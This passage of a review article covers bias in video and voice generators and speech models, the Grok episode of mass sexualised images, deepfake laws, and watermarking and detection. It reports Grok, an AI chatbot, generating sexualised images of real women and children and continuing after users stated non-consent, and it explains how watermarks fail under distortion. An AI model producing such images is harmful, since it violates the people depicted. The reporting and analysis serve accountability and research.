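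There is much less evidence about the commercial models now in use. Park and colleagues' 12 clips from Veo 3.1 cover only three stories and include no count of gender or race across occupations. Sun and colleagues' method would work on any generator, and researchers would not have to type in thousands of prompts by hand if companies offered software access. Audits would also be more useful if developers let researchers keep using versions withdrawn from the public, to check whether newer versions had improved.

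## Accents and disabilities in cloned voices

Research on bias in speech technology began with software that transcribes speech. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues reported that five commercial systems got an average of 35 percent of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19 percent for white ones. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap in four commercial systems as they stood in 2022. Error rates were 20 percent for Black speakers, 15 percent for white speakers, 23 percent for Mexican American speakers and 21 percent for Yakama (Native American) speakers. The smaller gap does not show that the software had improved, because the study used only four speakers per group and had them read word lists, which are easier to transcribe than conversation. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer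 and colleagues, 2026) found that two of three models transcribed six English accents about equally well, with error rates of 5.8 to 9.1 percent. The study used cloned voices, though, and cloning can make accented speech easier to understand.

### Two voice services and five English accents

Voice generators can have the opposite problem, producing speech that is easy to understand but no longer sounds like the speaker. *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, using African, American, Australian, British and Indian English.

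The study first tested the ready-made voices that the services offer. In an online survey, 250 people rated voices labeled with their own accent, without knowing about the match, and guessed each voice's accent. Another 250 people compared recordings of strangers with clones of those recordings. Finally, 26 people sent in a one-minute recording of themselves and listened to their own clones during an interview.

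The table shows how many listeners agreed with the accent label on the ready-made voices.

| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Most listeners who disagreed with a voice's accent label thought the voice was American or British. Sound quality ratings hardly differed by accent. On a five-point scale, the other four accents scored 0.07 to 0.16 points above American, within the margin of error. But most people who rated ElevenLabs' "Indian" voices did not think they were hearing an Indian accent, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well the service produces one.

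The survey of clones found no clear disadvantage for any accent either. Listeners rated the match between the clone's accent and the original at 78.5 percent for ElevenLabs and 69 percent for Speechify, with little variation between accents.

In interviews, however, 15 of the 26 speakers complained that Speechify had weakened their accent, replaced it with a wrong one or removed it. They were two of the six Americans and 13 of the 20 others, including all five British speakers, although British is supposedly one of the favoured accents. One of the five had a northern English accent and another a Welsh one, so Speechify may have shifted their accents towards a more standard British or American one. ElevenLabs did better, though six speakers, four of them American, found their accent exaggerated or artificial.

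People know their own voices much better than strangers do, which probably explains much of the difference between the survey and the interviews. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) cites an experiment in which speakers correctly distinguished their own recordings from clones 87 percent of the time, mainly by accent and rhythm. The survey also used a public archive of recordings, mostly of immigrants, sorted by country of origin, so some recordings may not have had the accent the researchers expected.

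Not all speakers objected to losing their accent. Five could imagine using a clone for work, such as giving a presentation, and liked how polished and accent-free the Speechify version sounded. Others felt excluded or mocked by the available voices. One Indian speaker avoided a voice assistant's only Indian accent because it sounded like an imitation of how Indians are supposed to talk. Since preferences differ, a service could reasonably offer both a faithful clone and a more neutral one.

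*It's not a representation of me* also reports less "accent dilution" with Speechify for speakers who are neither American nor British, but this contradicts the interviews. The remark may refer to the ready-made voices, where Speechify's labels were more accurate. The tests date from 2024, and both services may have changed considerably since.

### Where listeners and software disagree

Developers often check a clone with speaker-recognition software, which converts each recording into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such software detects a lost accent. The researchers cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 speakers with heavy regional accents, using ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice and about 20 seconds of audio per speaker.

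The distance between an original and its clone means little by itself, because two real recordings of one person also differ. The team therefore subtracted the average distance between a speaker's own recordings, $\bar d_{OO}$, from the average distance between originals and clones, $\bar d_{OC}$:

$$\Delta = \bar d_{OC} - \bar d_{OO}$$

These are the results from one of the five recognition models they used.

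| Average distance | Standard Mandarin | Accented Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original to clone | 0.416 | 0.491 |
| Original to the same speaker's other originals | 0.337 | 0.417 |
| Added by cloning ($\Delta$) | 0.079 | 0.074 |

Clones of accented speakers differed more from the originals, but those speakers' real recordings also varied more. With that variation subtracted, none of the five models showed a reliable difference between accented speakers and the others.

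The 67 native Mandarin speakers who rated the same recordings did judge clones of accented speakers to be less like the originals than clones of standard speakers. The odds of a higher similarity rating were about 3.7 times as great for standard speakers with AnyVoice, and about 3.4 times as great with MiniMax. ElevenLabs showed no reliable gap, but its clones got lower similarity scores for both groups. Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speakers. This suggests that cloning moves an accent towards the standard, which makes the speech clearer but removes some of the speaker's identity.

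The accented recordings came from a collection of conversations and the standard ones from a collection made for speech synthesis, so some of the gain in clarity may come from replacing casual speech with careful reading. The team also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own dialect region, who might have found the originals perfectly clear.

Speaker-recognition scores could still lead a developer to conclude that a model works equally well for everyone when listeners would disagree. Developers can adjust accent separately, at least to some extent. In *Accent Analogy Guidance*, Cho and Lee (2026) studied dubbing, where a speaker's accent in one language leaks into speech generated in another. They estimated the accent from a synthetic voice speaking both languages and subtracted it. One model then scored 4.28 out of 5 for a native-sounding accent with a speaker similarity of 0.29,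 whereas the usual adjustment would have left a similarity of only 0.02. An AI model rated the accents, and the method did not help one of the five generators tested.

### Copying speech affected by dysarthria

Dysarthria is speech made unclear by a motor disorder, such as cerebral palsy or the nerve disease ALS. In *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, Anuprabha M, Gurugubelli and Vuppala (2025) used F5-TTS, an open voice-cloning model, to clone the voices of speakers with and without dysarthria. They measured how clearly each clone spoke, how much it sounded like the original speaker, and how well it kept the prosody, the rhythm and melody of the speech.

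For clarity, they ran speech-recognition software on each original and its clone, and calculated how far the share of wrong words fell. If $m_h$ is the average fall for healthy speakers and $m_s$ the average for a group with dysarthria, the difference measure is $|m_h - m_s|$. To get the ratio for errors, the team did not divide the averages directly but first passed them through a function called softmax. The shared terms then cancel, leaving

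$$\text{ratio} = \frac{e^{m_h}}{e^{m_s}} = e^{-(m_s - m_h)}$$

For the most severe group, the difference is 0.52, and the published ratio is $e^{-0.52} \approx 0.59$. The ratio therefore gives no information beyond the difference, and it does not mean that one group's error rate was 59 percent of another's.

Each cell below gives the difference from healthy speakers, then the ratio. A perfectly even result would be 0 and 1.

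| Aspect | Low severity | Middle severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity (word errors) | 0.02 / 0.97 | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.59 |
| Clarity (letter errors) | 0.01 / 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.80 | 0.28 / 0.75 |
| Likeness | 0.05 / 0.91 | 0.11 / 0.81 | 0.09 / 0.85 |
| Prosody | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.09 / 0.87 | 0.08 / 0.90 |

F5-TTS copied clarity less evenly across speakers than any other aspect of speech. For the group with the most severe impairments, word errors fell by 52 percentage points more than for healthy speakers, so the clones were far clearer than the people's own speech. The study calls this compromised intelligibility, which could suggest that the clones were hard to understand. A clearer clone may suit someone who wants to be understood, but it is a fault if the aim is to reproduce how the person speaks or to produce realistic examples for training other software.

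The clones copied likeness fairly evenly. Combining the two measures gives the underlying scores, since $m_h$ equals the difference divided by one minus the ratio. Healthy speakers score about 0.6 and the most severe group about 0.5.

The evidence on prosody is less certain. The same calculation gives a healthy score of 0.7 to 0.8 from the severity figures but nearly 3 from the study's comparison of men and women, so the published numbers cannot all be on one scale. The study also reports that prosody got worse with severity, but concludes that it remained stable. All these results come from only 11 speakers, two of them in the middle group.

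### When a different voice gets a different answer

Some newer models respond to speech without first turning it into text, so they can react to the speaker's voice as well as the words.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceBBQ*, adapted a written test of whether a model's answers follow stereotypes. They had 16 synthetic voices, male and female, American and British, read each passage aloud, and compared the answers. Bias scores run from −100 to 100 percent, with zero meaning no lean either way. Changing the speaker's gender moved the score of one model, LLaMA-Omni, by a statistically reliable 5.3 points on questions about social class and 4.0 on gender identity. Changing the accent had small reliable effects, of 1.1 and 1.5 points, on those two topics only. Some larger shifts, including one of 7.3 points, could have been due to chance. The voice hardly affected the other model, Qwen2-Audio.

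Choi and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the models process sound. LLaMA-Omni uses an existing audio encoder that its developers left unchanged, so details of the voice may pass straight through. But Choi and colleagues had expected the opposite result when they chose the two models, and they did not test their explanation by changing the encoder.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions about general knowledge in English, Chinese and Korean. Accent barely affected average accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 81 percent of the English questions correctly in American and British accents and 80 percent in an Indian accent. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, lowering its accuracy by up to 6.75 points. Language had the largest effect, with the model answering only about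 65 percent of questions correctly in Chinese and 63 percent in Korean.

Equal averages can hide many changes in individual answers. Wei and colleagues measured agreement between versions of the same question with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is how often two versions get the same answer and $P_e$ is how often they would by chance. For accent and gender, $\kappa$ was mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. If a model uses all four options equally often, $P_e$ is 0.25, and these $\kappa$ values mean that two versions of a question got different answers 15 to 45 percent of the time. This makes the answers less reliable for everyone but does not consistently disadvantage one accent. Some of the disagreement is unrelated to accent, since playing the recordings faster or slower also changed the answers.

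Open-ended questions leave more room for stereotypes. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models real recordings of people and asked for responses such as hobby suggestions, a short story about an imaginary person, or a review of a job candidate. They scored the difference between men and women as the percentage of answers that would have to change for the two groups to receive the same mix. The score averaged 14 for hobbies and about 2 for job reviews. The highest score was 46, from the model DeSTA, which tended to suggest cooking and yoga to women and hiking and martial arts to men. A score of 46 means that the answers for the two groups overlapped by 54 percent, although the study describes almost no overlap.

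The averages for accent were similar, about 12 for hobbies and 2 for job reviews. They are less reliable because some differences among six accent groups appear by chance, and only six of the 12 models showed a statistically reliable effect on hobbies.

To test whether some accents get worse help, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used voice cloning to produce the same 40 questions in six accents. They then had 18 people rank the written answers without knowing which voice had prompted them. The results imply that an answer to an Eastern European voice would rank above an answer to an American one only about 36 percent of the time, and an answer to a Chinese voice about 38 percent. Answers to Indian voices ranked highest, so the bias does not simply favour native speakers. An AI judge's ratings of the same answers showed no reliable overall effect of accent, which suggests that audits without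 human raters can miss this kind of bias.

The models were almost always polite, and their weak answers were mostly vague and short. Two of the three models also transcribed all the accents well, so misheard words cannot be the whole explanation. But each accent had only one male and one female voice, so an odd quality in one recording would look like accent bias.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

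The most common explanation is that too few recordings of some groups exist. Collections of dysarthric speech are tiny by the standards of modern training data. TORGO, which the F5-TTS study used, has eight speakers with dysarthria, while the voice model Higgs Audio V2 was trained on more than 10 million hours of speech.

Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning*, tested this explanation by adding data. They cloned the voices of TORGO's eight speakers with Higgs Audio V2, using one sentence of about seven seconds from each, and trained a speech recogniser on 15 hours of the synthetic speech. The table gives the recogniser's word error rates on real recordings.

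| Speakers | Before | Trained on real speech | Trained on clones | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (one person) | 82.3% | 60.2% | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| Moderate to severe (three) | 54.7% | 42.2% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Moderate (one) | 23.8% | 27.0% | 33.3% | 30.2% |
| Mild (three) | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 6.6% |

More data helped the people whom the recogniser had understood worst. Training on clones also lowered the error rate for 58 other speakers from 14.5 to 12.8 percent, which suggests that the recogniser had not simply learned those eight voices. Using more than about 20 hours of clones made the overall results worse, perhaps because the recogniser began to learn quirks of synthetic speech.

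Anuprabha M and colleagues found the opposite for severely dysarthric speech. When they added F5-TTS clones to the training data, the error rate for the low-severity test speaker fell from 53 to 37 percent, but the rate for the most severely affected speaker rose from 88 to 94 percent. The two experiments used different recognisers and cloning models, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. F5-TTS may have smoothed away too much of what makes severe dysarthria hard to recognise. Extra data therefore probably helps only if it preserves those unusual features. Both experiments tested speech recognition, so neither shows that more recordings would help a voice generator copy accents better.

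Another possible cause is **transcripts made by biased recognisers**. Developers of voice generators usually transcribe their recordings with software. If the software misidentifies a vowel and writes "pin" for "pen", the generator learns to connect the wrong word with that sound. Scott and colleagues provide evidence for the first step, finding that recognition errors tended to occur alongside specific vowel patterns, such as saying "cot" and "caught" differently, especially for Black speakers. None of these studies tested whether training a voice generator on corrected transcripts improved its accents.

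**Quality filters** could enlarge the gap. Suppose a developer keeps only recordings that the software transcribes perfectly. If it gets a share $w$ of words wrong and the errors are independent, a recording of $n$ words passes with probability

$$(1-w)^n$$

With Koenecke's error rates, a filter that accepted only error-free transcripts would keep about 12 percent of ten-word recordings by white speakers and 1.3 percent of those by Black speakers, turning a twofold gap in errors into a ninefold gap in training data. Real filters are usually looser, like the three-transcript check that Clark and colleagues used, though three programs can make the same mistake. The calculation shows how a filter could skew the training data, but none of these studies trained the same generator with and without one.

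Preference tuning could have a similar effect. Clark and colleagues used a speech recogniser to mark failed readings. If it also misrecognises strong accents, tuning would train their voice model to avoid those accents, though they did not report testing this.

Wei and colleagues found that transcribing speech before answering it made two models' answers more consistent across accents and genders, because the text leaves out the speaker's voice. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step also raised the agreement between its answers across accents by about a fifth. But transcription relies on the speech recogniser, so a model would still answer the wrong question when the recogniser misunderstands the speaker.

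### The risk of recording small groups

Better coverage means collecting more voices from the groups that the data leaves out. If a developer needs 5,000 voices to represent an accent, it must record a negligible share of American English speakers but half of a community of 10,000. Recordings of small groups also tend to come with labels that make speakers easier to identify. TORGO's documentation lists each speaker's sex and severity, and only one of the eight has ALS.

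Singh and colleagues' seven-second samples make recording easier for people who tire quickly when they speak. Seven seconds of audio is also enough for an impostor to clone a voice, so a theft like the one at Mercor would put everyone in such a collection at risk of impersonation.

For now, poor copying gives some speakers a little protection from impersonation. If a clone flattens someone's regional accent, a relative may notice that something is wrong, and fixing the accent removes that clue. Michel and colleagues' interviewees worried more about ElevenLabs' clones because they were more convincing. About half of the responses favoured a robotic-sounding clone, so that listeners could tell it was not human. If detection software also does worse on unusual voices, improving the clones before the detectors would leave these speakers more exposed.

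Developers of speech recognisers can reduce this risk by keeping the recordings under strict access controls and releasing only the trained model, which outputs text and cannot speak in anyone's voice. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, eight people's voices helped 58 others, who needed only the improved recogniser, not the recordings. Developers of voice generators have a harder problem, because the better their model learns to reproduce a small group's speech, the better it can impersonate the people in that group.

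## Grok's sexualised images and the rules on deepfakes

Faking someone's likeness doesn't require a copy of a model's weights. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, X users could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo of a real person, and Grok posted the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users began asking in late December for pictures of women and children without their clothes, in bikinis or in sexual poses.

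The requests surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Indicator reports that in one of them, Grok added a bikini to the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis. People also used Grok's separate app, where the results were private. The Internet Watch Foundation found that the app had produced sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

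xAI had courted users who wanted such material. In August 2025 it added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of that year.

### How many images, and of whom

Three groups sampled Grok's public posts, but they counted different things.

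| Who counted | Dates sampled | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

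Conger and colleagues, who made the Times estimate, used one AI model to find the images that contained women and another to classify whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. Applying 41 percent to all 4.4 million images gives 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, found 12,995 sexualised images in its random sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It scaled this up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days the center studied.

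The two totals conflict less than they seem to, because the Times counted only women. The Center's figure for women is almost 2 million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the European research group AI Forensics, also comes close to the Times's result. It found that 81 percent of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so about 43 percent of all the images showed women in minimal clothing.

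The figure for children is much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Errors in judging age could matter more. If the AI-assisted analysis had mistaken an adult for a child in one of every 1,000 images, about 20 of the 101 would be wrong. It could also have missed children. Bouchaud estimates that 2 percent of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but that share includes images that weren't sexual.

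None of the three groups could measure consent. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total presumably includes some people who asked for pictures of themselves, as well as jokes like Musk's. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the evidence because a picture of a child in swimwear may not meet the legal definition. But all three counts leave out everything people made privately in the app.

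### What xAI changed and what regulators have done

The images came from a service that xAI ran on its own machines and could change at any time. Nobody had stolen Grok's weights, and there is no evidence that anyone had poisoned its training data. On January 8 xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Microsoft could not restrict VibeVoice in this way once other people had the weights.

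Conger and colleagues found that, after the fix, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its app and website still made sexual content. A model cannot tell from a photo whether the person in it consents, but CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* describes a Reuters test in which Grok sexualised people even after the user had said that they did not consent.

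Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. By October 14 it had finished gathering evidence and was deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. If it thinks X has, it must publish a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. Ofcom could not investigate image-making in the separate Grok app because the UK's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots, so it had to negotiate with the company, now called SpaceXAI. The company has since blocked people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images in the app. Users could probably get around this with a VPN.

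The European Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act was also still open in early December 2026. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". xAI changed the service within about two weeks of the surge, while both regulators were still undecided 11 months later. Public pressure worked much faster than the investigations in this case, though an investigation may still deter other companies.

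### The laws on sexual deepfakes

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. This part already applied during the Grok scandal, but the duties on platforms began only on May 19, 2026. According to the US consumer protection agency (FTC, 2026), platforms must now let people request removal and must take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours. A platform that fails to comply can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

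This duty would have done little to stop the surge on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the average rate at 190 sexualised images a minute, which would add about 550,000 during a single 48-hour deadline. Victims also have to find the pictures before they can ask for their removal. The phrase "identical copies" is narrow too, because a platform that compares only hashes would miss a cropped or recompressed copy, as with LAION's picture fingerprints.

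The law is better suited to dealing with services that ignore victims altogether. The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, because they appeared to give victims no way to ask for images to be removed.

#### The EU ban on nudification

The European Union went further and banned the tools themselves. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, both in force since December 2, 2026. One covers systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The first applies to audio as well as images and video, so it can cover a fake sexual recording in someone's cloned voice.

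Companies may not put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to produce this material, or if it foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without "significant technical modification" and lacks adequate safeguards. The law's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. The law firm William Fry's guide *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) concludes that contract terms alone would probably not be enough. That would have mattered for X, whose response in January stressed punishing users who requested illegal content. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

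The ban covers images of exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and explicitly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Most images of adults in bikinis are therefore legal to generate under this rule, although the Center counted them as sexualised. A company could comply fully and still run a tool that puts strangers in bikinis. The American law has a similar limit. Legislators had good reason to set this limit, since a wider ban could stop clothing shops from letting customers try on swimwear virtually.

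Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. For Grok on X the criticism is fair, because the Digital Services Act already applied. It is weaker for small nudification sites, which fall outside the duties on very large platforms. The two laws also depend on each other. Under the regulation, officials examining AI built into a very large platform start with the platform's own risk assessment, and X's assessments left Grok out. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate by itself, but the clear rule Vergnolle requests on which services a platform must include in its assessment would help to enforce both laws.

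Enforcement has barely begun. On December 3, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Putting pressure on app stores and search engines makes sense because an anonymous site abroad can ignore a fine but still needs customers to find it.

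#### The duty to mark generated media

The AI Act also requires makers of generative systems to mark their audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. According to William Fry, this has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, and since December 2 to older ones. People and companies that publish deepfakes in a professional capacity have had to disclose them since August 2. The highest fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. A voluntary code of practice, published in June, offers one accepted way to comply.

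#### When the model runs on a private computer

All these rules are easiest to apply to a company that runs its own service. They are much less effective when someone downloads a model and uses it at home.

| Rule | Company running a service | Publisher of open weights | Person using the model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Must remove reported images if it hosts users' posts | No duty over images that others make | Commits a crime by publishing an intimate image, not by making one |
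| EU ban | Needs adequate safeguards | Faces the same test | Exempt if the use is purely personal; national criminal law still applies |
| EU marking duty | Must mark its output | Must supply a system that marks its output | Can remove the marking step |

One advantage of the American law is that a platform has to remove a reported image whether it came from Grok or from a model on somebody's laptop, so the victim doesn't need to know how it was made. The law can do nothing about an image that stays on the laptop or circulates in a private chat without the victim's knowledge.

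How far the EU ban reaches open models will depend on what counts as a significant modification. Hawkins showed that people can adapt an open image model to a particular person in minutes by training an add-on file. If regulators treat that as trivial, almost every publisher of an open image model is responsible for what the model produces with an add-on. If they treat it as significant, the original publisher is not responsible, but whoever shares the add-on is, at least where its purpose is plainly sexual. The second reading seems fairer to developers, and it would still cover many of the files that Hawkins counted. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

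Systems under free and open-source licences remain fully subject to the marking duty, according to Conventus Law's summary of separate draft guidelines from May 2026. A publisher can comply by including a watermarking step, even though anyone who runs the model can skip it. The guidelines also limit the exemption for personal use, which does not cover someone who shares a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise a policy.

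### How generated media is traced

**Watermarks.** An audio watermark is usually a faint pattern that a trained network adds to the sound and a second network looks for. Video watermarks do the same with small changes to the pixels, often spread over many frames. Many systems hide a short string of bits. The detector reads the bits back and compares them with the expected string, but it has to tolerate some errors, because compression and background noise damage the pattern. If the string has $n$ bits and the detector requires at least $k$ correct ones, the chance that an unmarked file passes by accident is

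$$P = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}$$

With a threshold of 27 matching bits out of 32, the detector wrongly flags about 1 in 18,000 unmarked files. If compression makes it misread 10 percent of bits on average, it still recognises about 91 percent of marked files, but if that rises to 25 percent, it recognises only about 15 percent. Lowering the threshold would catch more marked files but also wrongly flag more genuine recordings.

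In practice, watermarks fail because the file gets processed. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarking methods against 109 versions of 22 kinds of distortion, including ordinary signal processing, re-recording and AI-based processing. No method survived them all. A scammer needs only one distortion that works and can try several in an afternoon, at least where the detector is public.

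A signed provenance record works much like the signature on a model file. The generator or camera attaches a note of how it made the file, together with a hash of the content, and signs both. Editing software can add its own signed entry. The main standard is Content Credentials. A valid record is strong evidence, but it is stored alongside the picture and sound, so a screenshot or re-encoded copy does not include it.

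In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video carrying Content Credentials to eight large social platforms. The signature worked, but only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. A missing record isn't evidence of a fake, because most genuine photos have never had one.

A detector trained on labelled examples of real and generated media needs no cooperation from whoever made the file, so it is the only one of these tools that can work on the output of a private model whose user has removed the watermark. Deezer's music detector suggests the approach can work well on known generators, but unfamiliar material is much harder to classify.

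*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested this with deepfakes that people encountered in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine file. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Compared with older test sets, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, enough to take a nearly perfect detector down to about the level of guessing. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

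Even a decent detector can mislead when fakes are rare. If a share $s$ of files is fake, and the detector flags a share $h$ of the fakes and a share $f$ of the genuine files, then the chance that a flagged file is really fake is

$$\frac{s\,h}{s\,h + (1-s)\,f}$$

If 1 percent of files are fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but also flags 5 percent of genuine files, only about 15 percent of the flagged files are fake. A platform that deleted every flagged file would mostly be deleting genuine ones.

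### Detectors that err more for some groups

The false-alarm rate $f$ may also differ between groups. If it were 10 percent for one group in the example above, only about 8 percent of the flagged files from that group would be fake, and its members' genuine recordings would be flagged twice as often.

Trinh and Liu (2021), in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, tested three deepfake detectors on face collections balanced by race and gender and found that error rates differed between groups by up to 10.7 percentage points. Trinh and Liu traced part of the gap to a widely used training set that consists overwhelmingly of white people, most of them women. Many of its fakes also paste one person's face onto someone of another race or gender, so a detector can learn to look for the mismatch instead of signs of manipulation. Detectors trained on a different set, made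 by blending pictures, wrongly singled out Asian women in particular.

There is similar evidence for voices. *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) ran six detectors of synthetic speech on more than 900,000 recordings and found that most were biased by gender, age and accent. A bank's detector might therefore reject a customer's real voice because of an unusual accent, while a cloning tool that smooths the accent away could produce a copy that sounds more like the speech the detector expects.

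Both studies tested older detectors, and the face study mostly concerned face swaps, so the size of today's gaps is uncertain. The cause probably persists, since new detectors also learn from whatever examples their makers can collect. Developers should publish false-alarm rates for each group, because an overall average can hide that a detector is nearly useless for one of them.

### How common deepfakes are

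The figure officials quote most often is weak. The British government estimates that people shared 8 million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. The earlier number comes from a 2023 forecast by DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection, and covers video and voice clips on social media. The 8 million is probably an extrapolation, and nobody appears to have counted the clips. It is exactly what 500,000 becomes after doubling every six months for two years, and the European Parliament's research service called it a projection.

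The Grok data suggest that such a total means little without a definition of what it counts. If the Center's estimate is right, one chatbot made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, more than a third of the supposed worldwide total for a year. In that case, the British figure either leaves out most edited photos or is far too low.

Counts from a single site are more reliable but are a poor guide to the rest of the internet. Conger and colleagues report that researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego found 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people on the forum Mr. Deepfakes at its peak in 2023. The forum closed in 2025. At the Times's estimate of 1.8 million images in nine days, Grok made 43,000 about every five hours, though a still image takes far less effort to make than a video.

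Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, repeats a claim that up to 95 percent of online deepfakes are nonconsensual pornography and that 99 percent of those target women, but does not say how they were counted. The second figure is in line with Hawkins's count of downloadable models. The first depends heavily on where the counters looked. A search of pornography sites would overstate the share of pornography because it would miss adverts that use AI to impersonate public figures. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that in December 2026 the European Commission said it had found millions of deceptive adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Some of them used AI in this way, but the Commission did not say how many.

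Cloned voices are the hardest to count. Researchers could sample Grok's pictures because X displayed them, but they have no such access to fraudulent phone calls. The FBI's loss figures do not separate out voice scams, and they include only losses reported by people who realised they had been deceived.
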